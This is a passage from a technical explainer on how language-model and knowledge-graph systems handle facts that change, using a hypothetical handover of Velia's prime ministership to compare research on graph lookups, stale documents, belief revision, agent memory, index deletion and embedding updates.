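GPT-5 mini wrote the training text from the graph, turning groups of YAGO facts into about 37,000 encyclopedia-style paragraphs and marking each fact. The researchers then converted each marked fact into a lookup and its result. They sampled the facts so that each of the 99 relations appeared at least 1,000 times, however rare it was in YAGO. Models trained with 100 or fewer examples per relation hardly ever wrote a correct lookup.

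During training, the model learns to predict each word *x*ₜ from the words before it by minimising:

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

The mask *m*ₜ is 0 for words that came from the graph and 1 for all others. A paragraph about Velia would therefore train the model to write the lookup and the surrounding text, but not to predict "Ben Okoro". The researchers replaced the results of a tenth of the lookups with the failure marker so that the model would learn to continue without a result.

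On the altered version of YAGO, KARLA gave the graph's answer to 96.1% of the questions without any further training:

| Popularity of the entity | KARLA | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Highest quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |

KARLA's accuracy depends little on how well known an entity is, because a correct lookup returns the graph's value however often a different value appeared in the model's training data. Most of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or entity.

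The score therefore mainly measures whether the model writes the right lookup. Each question covered a single fact, so the test doesn't show whether the text after the inserted name would fit that name. A letter could begin "Dear Prime Minister Okoro" and then praise his leadership of the Civic Union, which is Silva's party. In the researchers' test passages, the graph supplied 22% of the text, and the model had to write the rest.

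KARLA's advantage on unaltered facts depended on the task. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it answered 80.9% of questions about obscure entities correctly, compared with 56.2% for graph retrieval and 23.4% for the model alone. In biographies, the share of correct claims was about the same for KARLA and graph retrieval, with graph retrieval slightly ahead for three of the four model sizes. KARLA's biographies contained more claims, about 40 each compared with just over 30 for graph retrieval.

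### Why 96.1% and 30% aren't comparable

It would be wrong to read the two scores as progress from 30% in 2020 to 96.1% in 2026, because the tests differ in several ways:

- People wrote the FreebaseQA questions for quizzes. KARLA's questions follow templates such as "Who is the leader of Bulgaria?", which almost name the relation.
- The memory of Facts as Experts had a direct fact for only 2,440 of the 3,996 FreebaseQA test questions. Even with the original answers, the model got at most 63.3% right.
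- Verga and colleagues replaced individual answers, which left related facts in place. Crespin and colleagues replaced everything about an entity at once.
- Apart from its memories, the 2021 version of Facts as Experts had about 0.1 billion parameters, compared with KARLA's 4 billion.

The comparison between KARLA and graph retrieval is fairer, since both used the same model, graph and questions. But only KARLA's model had been trained for its task.

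### What KARLA would get wrong in Velia

If several triples match a lookup, KARLA picks one at random, which would cause the most trouble for a graph that keeps its history. Picking at random works in a biography, where any of a singer's awards will do. But if Velia's entry still lists Silva alongside the current prime minister, and the lookup ignores end dates, KARLA will answer Silva half the time. With ten former prime ministers listed, it would be wrong ten times in eleven. The software should therefore give KARLA a copy of the graph that contains only current facts, although KARLA then couldn't answer questions about the past.

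A failed lookup can also lead to an outdated answer. If an editor ends Silva's term a few minutes before adding Okoro, the lookup finds nothing, and the model may answer "Ana Silva" from its weights. The failure marker at least lets the application detect the failed lookup and withhold the answer.

Each relation has its own token, so adding a relation to the graph's vocabulary requires more training. KARLA also depends on matching names to entities, which was easy in the tests. Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia titles in the questions about obscure entities, and with those titles a simpler matching method changed the score by only about a point. Matching names in news articles and users' requests would be harder. Each lookup also follows only one relation, and the researchers have left questions requiring several lookups to future work. For example, "Which party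 does Velia's prime minister belong to?" requires one lookup to find Okoro and another to find his party.

### Training a model without the facts

The weights would be a less dangerous fallback if the model had never learned that Silva was prime minister. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to train such a model from scratch in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, and later renamed the approach "limited memory". They used another model to mark the facts in a large sample of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million triples. They then trained the new model on the text with database lookups inserted, using a mask like KARLA's to keep it from learning to predict the values.

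The mask only partly kept the model from learning facts. With the database, the largest model completed 58.1% of a set of factual statements correctly. With the database switched off, it still completed 38.5% correctly, compared with 52.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The model could therefore still give an old name when a triple was missing.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion but not replacement. They removed facts about some of the 200 fictional authors in a standard benchmark, and a statistical test could no longer distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never seen those facts. The deletion did not affect the model's other answers. The researchers expect replacing a fact to be just as simple, but they report no score for it.

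One weakness is that the model writes its lookups in free text, and the software returns the closest match above a similarity threshold. If the graph had no head of government for Velia, the search might return the head of state instead. The largest model also had only 382 million parameters, so it's unclear whether the method would work for models as large as those people use today.

KARLA and this method both need access to the model's training, which users of a commercial model usually don't have. A developer can get a similar guarantee by having software fetch the name and put it into a letter template, so that the model writes only the body. For free text, software can compare the officeholders named in the finished answer with the graph. A developer can also describe the available lookups in the prompt. In tests by Crespin and colleagues, this gave 41.7% accuracy on obscure entities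 with the 4-billion-parameter model, about half of KARLA's score. But that was a base model, and current commercial models are much better at calling tools.

### When the model is right and the document is stale

A model trained after the handover might already give the correct name, Okoro. If the system then retrieves an article from February, the safest response is to ignore it, but Ahmed and colleagues found that models often follow such documents.

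One remedy for a model that ignores the graph is to instruct it to follow the retrieved text when that text conflicts with what the model learned in training. Ahmed and colleagues found that this instruction made stale documents much more harmful. The share of medical answers that these documents overturned rose from 30% to 66% for a small Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a small Qwen model. Larger models weren't reliably safer. Stale documents overturned 17% of Llama 70B's correct answers about software but 91% of those about medicine.

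The same instruction can therefore correct an error when the prompt contains Okoro's triple, as on 21 March, but cause one when the prompt contains the February article. To apply it safely, the system needs to know whether the text in the prompt is still valid.

Dates alone don't give the model enough information. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which official guidance had changed on a known date, and showed models the old guidance twice, once with a date when it still applied and once with a date when it no longer did. A model should have followed the guidance the first time and rejected it the second. With dates only, Qwen 72B did both in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen did both in all 50 cases, and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The small models improved much less.

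This result differs from Murshed's finding that adding years raised accuracy to about 96%, because Murshed's prompts nearly always contained both the old and the new value. The model only had to pick the later one. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the prompt contained only the old guidance. A model given only a February article that calls Silva prime minister can see the article's date, but it can't learn from the article that she left in March.

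Asking the model whether a document is out of date doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Models also sometimes labelled a document as superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway.

Software can remove some stale documents before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by both relevance and date, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Even when the dates are right, a recent document can contain outdated facts, as when a long April article about Silva's career mistakenly describes her as prime minister in one sentence.

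### Which source to trust

The graph, a retrieved document and the model's weights can each be the one that is out of date. In Velia, the dates in the graph and the document are enough to settle the following cases:

| Question | Graph | Document | Right answer | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March: "Who is prime minister?" | Silva, no end date, last confirmed on 1 March | Report of 16 March that Okoro took office on the 14th | Okoro | The handover came after the graph's last confirmation. |
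| 21 March: "Who is prime minister?" | Okoro, from 14 March | February article that calls Silva prime minister | Okoro | Okoro's term began after the article appeared. |
| 21 March: "Who was prime minister on 1 March?" | Silva until 14 March, then Okoro | Report of 16 March that Okoro took office on the 14th | Silva | Only Silva's term covers 1 March. |

The question on 18 March shows the danger of relying heavily on the graph for answers. KARLA would look up the prime minister correctly but insert Silva's name, because the graph was still wrong that day. A model that read the newspaper report would do better. Software can detect the problem only if the graph records the date a fact was last confirmed, which can be later than the date it was entered. The "confirm" operation in EMERGE identifies texts that support a stored triple, so a system could save the date of each such text.

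The graph records when the old information in the February article stopped being true, which is what the models in the experiments needed. The software can leave the article out or add a line saying that Silva's term ended on 14 March 2026. Both steps require the retrieval system to fetch the triple's dates along with the name.

For facts that change, the system should trust the model's weights least, because facts recalled from them come with neither a date nor a source. Ahmed and colleagues tested twelve models on medical guidance that had changed. All twelve did well on changes made years earlier, but their accuracy on recent changes ranged from 61% to 90% without documents. If a model's own answer differs from a dated document, that is a reason to check the graph or search for newer reports, but not to prefer the model's answer.

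When the sources can't settle the question, the answer should give the conflicting names with their dates. It also helps to record where each name came from, as KARLA's markers do for values from the graph. If a letter goes to Silva on 21 March, a developer can then tell whether to correct a triple, remove an old article, or fix a failed lookup.

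## Whether language models revise conclusions after a fact changes

By 21 March, the model's prompt can include Okoro's name and start date. Suppose a user asked on 18 March whether Silva sits on the security council and now asks again in the same conversation. No single triple gives the answer, so the model has to combine facts and rules.

A rule engine would derive Silva's seat again from her party leadership. A language model has no separate step for this. It works from the text of the conversation, which still contains the old statement that Silva is prime minister and the model's own answer of 18 March. It also keeps no record of the reasons for that answer, whereas a truth maintenance system would have stored the answer and its reasons. A later instruction to disregard the old statement does not remove it from the prompt, and nothing forces the model to work out the answer again.

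### Losing one of two reasons

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this on ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question from a set of evidence, *E*₀. The researchers then withdrew some items, *R*, and asked the same question again, with the whole conversation still in the prompt. The correct answer was now the one that followed from the remaining evidence, *E*₁ = *E*₀ \ *R*.

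Silva's council seat would look like this in their format. The model receives the two membership rules and two facts, that Silva is prime minister and that she leads the Civic Union. It has to say whether "Silva is a member of the council" is true, false or unknown, and the right answer is "true". The second question has two versions:

| Withdrawn | What still supports her seat | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
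| Silva is prime minister | Her party leadership | True |
| Both facts about Silva | Nothing | Unknown |

Park and colleagues scored the two versions separately because a model that changes its answer after every withdrawal gets only the second right, while one that always repeats its answer gets only the first right. Earlier tests of belief revision left out the first version, in which the answer should stay the same. For example, ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, and Belief-R adds premises instead of withdrawing them.

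The study used four datasets. In SimplePriority, the model picks one of three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. bAbI asks where somebody is, given reports of people's movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement follows from premises, and ProofWriter's items closely resemble the one about Silva. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for answers with and without a short written reason:

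| Dataset | First answer | Should stay, no reason | Should change, no reason | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The 93.1% on SimplePriority is less impressive than it looks, because a model can do well on those cases just by avoiding the candidate who has lost priority. In one example, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Gemma 3 27B treated S as out of the contest and chose X, explaining that X had "the highest score at 774". A model that made the same mistake about Velia would conclude that Silva had left the council because she is no longer prime minister.

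The averages combine very different results from individual models. Without a written reason, Qwen3 32B kept the right answer on SimplePriority 97.8% of the time and OLMo 3 7B 0.2% of the time. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3 14B scored 17.1%, below the 4-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 32B also scored only 28.2% on ProofWriter. Some of the low scores on FOLIO and ProofWriter reflect the difficulty of the problems, because the models often got the first question wrong too. But in one FOLIO example, the withdrawn premise (Anna is a teacher) is irrelevant to the conclusion (a cat called Milo is an animal). Models may therefore change their answers partly because a premise has been withdrawn, even when it doesn't affect the conclusion.

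Models did much better on average when they wrote a reason before answering, but the gains were uneven. On the SimplePriority cases where the answer should stay the same, Qwen3 14B improved from 17.1% to 97.5%, while Mistral 7B improved only from 5.4% to 9.0%. No model scored above 60% on the matching ProofWriter cases. The reasons were short, so models that reason at length would probably do better.

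Instructions helped only a little. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and to keep the previous answer if that evidence still supported it. In cases where the answer should not change, this raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be careful.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on 250 base cases from a dataset, each in both versions, the same five models gained between 31.5 and 53.2 points on that dataset's unchanged answers. Gemma 3 12B went from 17.0% to 84.2% on ProofWriter. But little of this improvement carried over to other tasks. Training on SimplePriority added 6.0 points on FOLIO and 2.0 on ProofWriter, but Llama 3.1 8B got worse on both. The models may have learned how to answer each kind of question without learning a general method of revision.

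To test whether the earlier answer in the prompt was to blame, Park and colleagues blocked attention to it from the last position of the input. On SimplePriority, this changed accuracy on the unchanged answers by less than a point, while blocking attention to the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. The other datasets showed no consistent pattern. The block covered only part of the model's processing, so the test can't rule out the earlier answer as a cause, but it gives little reason to think that deleting that answer would be enough.

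### When the news only implies the change

In these tests, a message stated exactly what had been withdrawn, but news reports are often less direct. Suppose a newspaper reports in June 2026 that Ana Silva has presented her credentials as Velia's ambassador to Portugal. The report doesn't mention the Civic Union, but Velian law bars diplomats from party office. She must have resigned as party leader, and so has lost her last claim to a seat on the council.

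Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. A later message *m*ₙ, combined with general knowledge *K*, rules out an earlier value *v*ₒ of some attribute *a*:

*m*ₙ ⊨_K ¬*v*ₒ(*a*)

In addition, no message may have stated outright that the old value has ended. These cases fall into two types. In Type I, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In Type II, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and never mentions cycling again. Silva's embassy is a Type II case.

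STALE has 400 such scenarios, written by language models and reviewed by human experts. Each is buried in up to 150,000 tokens of chat, most of it unrelated. Three questions follow, which for Silva might be:

- Direct question: "Does Ana Silva still lead the Civic Union?"
- False premise: "As Ana Silva leads the Civic Union, can you draft her invitation to the party leaders' debate?"
- Planning: "Who should get the papers for next week's security council meeting?"

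The table gives the percentage of correct responses, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini:

| System | Direct question | False premise | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
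| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
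| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Models made the most errors on prompts with false premises. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 92% of the Type I changes when asked directly, but its responses accepted the outdated premise in 70% of the same scenarios. An official who asks a model for Silva's invitation would therefore probably get one, even if the model can correctly answer a direct question about her resignation.

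Gemini's lead over the other models may be somewhat inflated, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the responses. The judge agreed with people 95.8% of the time. Some scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The benchmark's intended conclusion is that the user has moved, but a careful assistant might reasonably ask whether that is true before assuming it.

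Most of the memory systems did no better than GPT-4o-mini on its own. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best existing system, more closely. It retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the planning questions, but 78.6% of the responses to those questions were still wrong. The problem began when LightMem stored the new message. In 60.5% of cases, the old memory was among the three that LightMem compared with the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

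### Deciding what else a change affects

CUPMem, the remedy that Chao and colleagues propose, makes these decisions before any question arrives:

1. A language model reads each new conversation and extracts possible changes in the user's situation.
2. Software collects the stored memories on the same subject and on subjects that the change could affect. A house move, for instance, leads it to check memories about commuting.
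3. The model decides whether to keep each memory, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the model answers from the active memories and treats stale ones as history.

The second and third steps work much like delete-and-rederive, but use a model's judgment instead of rules. With GPT-4o-mini, they raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Planning improved least, and CUPMem did worse there than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without a memory system. CUPMem also relies on a fixed list of subjects designed for everyday life. A version for Velia would need to include the link between diplomatic posts and party offices.

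Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, delay the check until an agent returns to a task that others have continued. One model call looks broadly for events that could undermine the agent's saved notes, and another examines each suspected pair. They tested this on Type II scenarios from STALE, adapted for teams of agents:

| Model | Best simpler method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
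| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

Switching from Qwen to Gemini raised scores more than adding TRACE to either model. MemStrata's rule, which retires a fact when a new one has the same key, scored only 28.7% with Qwen. The rule probably misses cases such as a broken leg interrupting a cycling habit, because the two facts have different keys. TRACE gave no consistent gain on another benchmark, where messages stated the replacements explicitly. On a subset of the STALE scenarios, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE (80.6% against 58.9%), but it used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE.

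Checking a finished answer for outdated assumptions is difficult. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, had models do this with draft responses. Even GPT-5.5 found only 38% of the outdated assumptions in answers to planning questions, because the drafts relied on the old facts without stating them. For example, a list of addresses for the council papers may include Silva's without stating that she is a member.

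Their own system therefore also starts from the changes, listing what has changed and checking whether the draft fits each new value. Before a proposed change can trigger a correction, ordinary code checks that the quoted evidence appears in the stored conversations and that the new statement is later than the old one, but not whether the new statement rules out the old one. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the system scored 73.6% on the full STALE benchmark, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version without these checked changes. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2%, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the system showed no gain.

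The models tested already have stronger successors, which will probably recognise more implied changes. But the system still has to find the evidence, and the news about the embassy has few words in common with a question about council papers. Sun and He's retrieval method, designed for this problem, found both the old and the new statement in 58% of scenarios.

### Questions that need several updated facts

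A question can also require more than one current fact. To answer "Where was the wife of Velia's prime minister born?", a system has to find Okoro, then his wife, then her birthplace. If it uses Silva at the first step, everything after that is wrong.

FactConsolidation, the task with numbered facts, includes such questions, taken from a test for models with edited weights. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* reports that on the longest lists, GPT-5-mini answered 28% correctly and no other system got above 7%. Length was a large part of the problem. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% correctly when the list had 6,000 tokens and 14% when it had 32,000.

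Using the original question to search for the facts doesn't work well either, because it names neither Okoro nor his wife. In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, one system answered all 200 single-fact questions correctly but only 45 of the 200 that required several facts.

Reddy and Challaram split each question into steps and picked the newest value at each step before moving on. With this method, GPT-4o-mini scored 27% on the longest lists and GPT-4o scored 41%. Splitting the question lowered o4-mini's score on the shortest list from 80% to 52%, but raised it from 14% to 42% at 32,000 tokens.

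Errors accumulating across steps do not fully explain the wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 82% of single-fact questions correctly with the same method, and the multi-step questions averaged about 2.6 steps. If the model were as reliable at each step as on single-fact questions, about 60% of its answers should have been correct. Most failures began when the model extracted the wrong fact at the first step. Errors in the answer key could also lower even a perfect system's score here by up to 17 points.

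The simple program by Pakhomov and Nijkamp did far better. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly. Half of the questions required several facts, so it must have answered at least 60% of that half correctly, more than twice GPT-5-mini's score on the longest lists. The program had an advantage because the facts were written in regular sentences that code could easily turn into triples, the form a knowledge graph already uses.

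### What to leave to a rule engine

A rule engine is still the better choice for the council's membership, because it needs no training. A developer could fine-tune a model to conclude that Silva keeps the seat after the handover, but would need correct answers for the training examples. Park and colleagues computed their answers by applying rules, and anyone who has the rules can run them directly.

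However, the engine can't use the report from Portugal unless somebody has entered the law about diplomats and party office. Without that law, it would keep listing Silva as a council member indefinitely. Nobody could write down every such rule in advance, but a language model may infer that an ambassador has probably given up a party post.

Models would probably do much better if they didn't have to revise anything, which software can arrange by starting a new conversation with only current facts and their dates in the prompt. The question about Silva's seat then becomes an ordinary reasoning problem. Park and colleagues' first-answer scores give a rough idea of the benefit. On FOLIO, models got 63.1% right from a fresh set of premises but only 30.9% after a withdrawal that should have changed nothing. The benefit on SimplePriority would probably be smaller than the first-answer scores suggest,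 because its first question didn't require comparing the candidates' scores.

The new prompt has to leave out old conclusions as well as old facts. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved about 85% of problems when they started from scratch. Given an outdated note about the result, with nothing to contradict it, they solved only about 10%. They resisted the outdated note when they had another note to compare it with, but they rarely recomputed the answer. A single leftover summary that lists Silva among the recipients could have the same effect on the council papers. A larger model may not prevent this kind of error. *Supersede* (2026) found that neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap when agents had to maintain changing facts in limited space, although training nearly doubled a small model's accuracy.

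A model and an engine can best handle the report about the embassy together. The model reads it and proposes that Silva's party leadership has ended, quoting the sentence and its date. Code checks the quotation, and an editor confirms the resignation with the party, since Silva might have received an exemption. Once the editor ends the leadership triple, the engine removes her seat and her access to classified papers. The model can then draft the letter to council members from a new prompt containing the current list.

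## Updating embeddings, summaries and model weights

By 21 March, an editor has corrected Velia's triple and a rule engine has corrected the council's membership. But the February summary of Silva's government is still in the search index, the graph embeddings still place her among the prime ministers, and the language model's weights still encode that she is in office. An editor cannot correct any of these by changing a line, so software has to produce the text or numbers again. The resources needed vary widely. Computing a new vector for one passage takes a fraction of a second, while retraining a large language model is usually possible only for its developer.

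### Text indexes

A text index stores a passage and its vector for each entry in the graph. The change of prime minister alters at least three passages, those for Velia, Silva and Okoro, and a fourth if the security council's entry names its chair. If the software has recorded which triples went into which passage, it can rewrite the affected passages and replace their vectors.

If an old passage stays in the index after its replacement is added, a search can return both versions. Some tools can't always remove the old one. LlamaIndex, a popular library for connecting language models to data, can delete a document by its identifier from most types of index, but LlamaIndex's *Document Management* notes that its tree index doesn't support deletion.

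Deletion is appropriate for passages that software generated from the graph. A newspaper article from February should stay in the index, with its date, because it correctly describes the government in that month.

### Community summaries

Some graph retrieval systems also write summaries in advance, so that they can answer broad questions such as "What are the main divisions in Velian politics?" The best known is Microsoft's GraphRAG. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes how it builds its index:

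1. The software splits the documents into passages and extracts entities, relations and claims from each.
2. It joins the results into a graph.
3. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into communities, groups of entities with many links among themselves.
4. A language model summarises the smallest communities first. For larger communities with too much material, it works from the summaries of the smaller ones inside them.

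Okoro's appointment affects the sentence that names the prime minister, and his new links to ministers may also move him from a community about regional politics to one about the government. If he moves, the summaries of both communities need rewriting, and so does every summary built on them.

Rebuilding the index from scratch is slow. *Position* (2026) puts the build time at about 4.7 hours for a million tokens of text, and notes that most systems therefore work from static snapshots. Incremental methods try to rebuild only the part affected by a change.

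LightRAG (Guo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) keeps a description of each entity and relation instead of community summaries. It merges each new document's graph into the existing one. When several documents describe the same entity, a language model combines the descriptions.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EraRAG*, group passages by similarity instead of by links. The software draws *k* random planes through the space of passage vectors and gives each passage a code of *k* bits, one for each plane, according to the side on which its vector *v* falls:

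code(*v*) = [sign(*v* · *h*₁), …, sign(*v* · *h*ₖ)]

EraRAG gives each passage a code that records which side of a set of random planes its embedding falls on. It groups passages with the same or similar codes, and a language model summarises each group. It then groups and summarises the summaries in the same way to build higher layers. Because EraRAG keeps the same planes, a passage's code never changes, and adding a new article means updating only the groups it joins and the summaries above them. Zhang and colleagues tested the system by starting with half of each document collection and adding the rest in ten steps. It used up to 57.6% fewer tokens and up to 77.5% less rebuilding time than RAPTOR, a similar system without incremental updates.

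EraRAG's update procedure accepts only new passages. When the article of 16 March arrives, the model replaces the group's summary with one based on all the group's passages, including any from February that call Silva prime minister. The new summary is current only if the model works out which passage is later.

*Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to update a graph's communities without regrouping it from scratch. They tested it in GraphRAG, starting with 9,500 articles and adding nine batches of five. Updating was 56 times faster than recomputing the communities each time and used 0.8% as many tokens for summaries, while the answers stayed about as accurate. The savings were this large partly because each batch was tiny. *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026)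 still describes community methods as needing full reconstruction, but this is no longer true of the grouping step.

The algorithm by Lin and colleagues handles removed links as well as new ones. In a fraud-detection test at ByteDance, they dropped the oldest links every day, and updating was 7.7 times as fast as recomputing. That test didn't include summaries, and the GraphRAG test didn't include removals. A developer whose system has both should also rewrite a summary whenever a fact inside its community changes. Silva and Okoro may both belong to the community for Velian politics before and after the handover, so checking only for changes in membership would miss the handover.

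### Removing a document from the index

The most direct test of removal is by Allu (2026), in *Lightfoot*, who reviewed the code of 17 open-source systems for graph retrieval. Only five could delete a document, and none had a documented test that the result matched an index that had never contained it. Allu then deleted 1,140 of 11,402 passages from three systems, including Allu's own, Lightfoot. The table also lists fast-graphrag, which has no delete function:

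| System | Time | Language-model calls | Same as a fresh index? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 9 seconds | 0 | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Lightfoot | 14 seconds | 0 | Yes |
| LightRAG | 3.7 hours | 2,187 | Not tested |
| fast-graphrag | Can't delete | – | – |

LightRAG is slow to delete passages because it merges descriptions. If a model has written one paragraph about Silva from five articles, the third article's contribution can't be separated out, so the model has to rewrite the paragraph from the other four. Each deleted passage takes about two model calls and twelve seconds on average, which is acceptable for withdrawing one article but not for removing a whole archive.

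Lightfoot avoids the problem by never merging text. Each entity description belongs to one passage, each fact lists the passages that support it, and fixed rules compute everything else from the passages that remain after a deletion. Allu calls a language model once per passage to extract the facts, and never for deletion or search. With the same ten-passage limit and prompt, Lightfoot and HippoRAG 2 were about equally accurate on three sets of questions.

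Exact deletion can fail in ways that are easy to miss. HippoRAG 2 links each entity to at most 100 others with similar names. When one of those is removed, the next most similar name doesn't take its place, although it would in a fresh index. None of the three standard datasets had an entity with that many similar names, so Allu built a collection of near-identical account and order names and deleted a quarter of the documents. This left HippoRAG 2 with 7,558 links, while a fresh index had 8,123. On the same collection, Lightfoot merged 201 of the 240 names into 73 wrong entities, and its deletions reproduced those mistakes exactly until Allu added a rule that names with different numbers can't match.

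Deleting an article is appropriate when its publisher withdraws it or somebody has a legal right to erasure. After a handover, the system needs to expire a fact and keep the article. *Beyond Vector Similarity* (2026) describes a small system with separate operations for removing an entity and expiring a relation. The system logs each change with a timestamp and refreshes an index based on word counts, without a language model. The paper also reports that Microsoft's team planned a command for adding new entities to GraphRAG's existing communities, which would not handle expiry.

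It may be simplest to leave the names of current officeholders out of summaries. A summary can refer to "the prime minister", and software can insert the name from the graph when a user asks. When the office changes hands, there is then much less to rewrite, although a paragraph about the government's policies will still need updating.

### Graph embeddings

A graph embedding is harder to update because a change to one triple affects vectors that other triples also use. TransE, one of the simplest methods, gives every entity and every relation a vector and scores a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) by:

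score = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

The score is the negative of a distance. It reaches its maximum of zero when the subject's vector plus the relation's vector equals the object's vector.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. Velia is at (1, 2), "head of government" is (3, 1), Silva is at (4, 3) and Okoro is at (1, 0). Velia plus the relation gives (4, 3), so Silva fits perfectly. A training step on Okoro's triple moves all three vectors in it. If each covers a third of the gap, Velia moves to (0, 1), the relation to (2, 0) and Okoro to (2, 1), and Okoro becomes the perfect fit. The table shows the effect on other triples, assuming that the unchanged facts also fitted perfectly beforehand:

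| Triple | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| (Velia, head of government, Okoro) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (Velia, head of government, Silva) | 0 | 2.83 |
| (Velia, capital, its capital city) | 0 | 1.41 |
| (neighbouring country, head of government, its prime minister) | 0 | 1.41 |

The last two facts did not change, but they now fit less well because one uses Velia's vector and the other uses the relation's vector. Further training can restore their fit, but it moves more vectors.

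A developer could protect the old facts by freezing every vector except Okoro's. His vector would then move to (4, 3), the same point as Silva's. The model would rank Okoro and Silva equally, because freezing the other vectors also preserves the stale fact.

This is a problem for most research on continual graph embedding, which updates vectors as the graph changes instead of retraining them from scratch. The usual task assumes that the graph only grows. *Multi-Faceted Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding for Semantic-Aware Link Prediction* (2026) defines the task as a series of additions and tests a model on facts from every snapshot so far to measure how much it has forgotten. *STCKGE* (2025) balances new vectors against old ones in a similar setting, and *Learning to Evolve* (2025) assumes that new entities arrive while the set of relations stays fixed. If Silva's triple came from an early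 snapshot, a model tested on all snapshots would get credit for still ranking her first, so high scores on these benchmarks are no evidence that a method can retire a fact.

Facts may need to be erased from an embedding, for example at the request of the person they describe. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tested two recent methods for doing this, GraphDPO and ZeroFisher. In one test with TransE, GraphDPO initially ranked the erased facts almost as low as a model retrained without them did. But users normally keep training an embedding as new facts arrive. When the tests included this further training, erased facts returned with both methods on every graph and type of embedding tested.

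Even a model retrained without a fact partly recovers it, because other facts in the graph predict it. Silva's party leadership, council seat and links to former ministers are all typical of a prime minister. The researchers therefore judged the erasing methods against a retrained model that had also gone through the later training.

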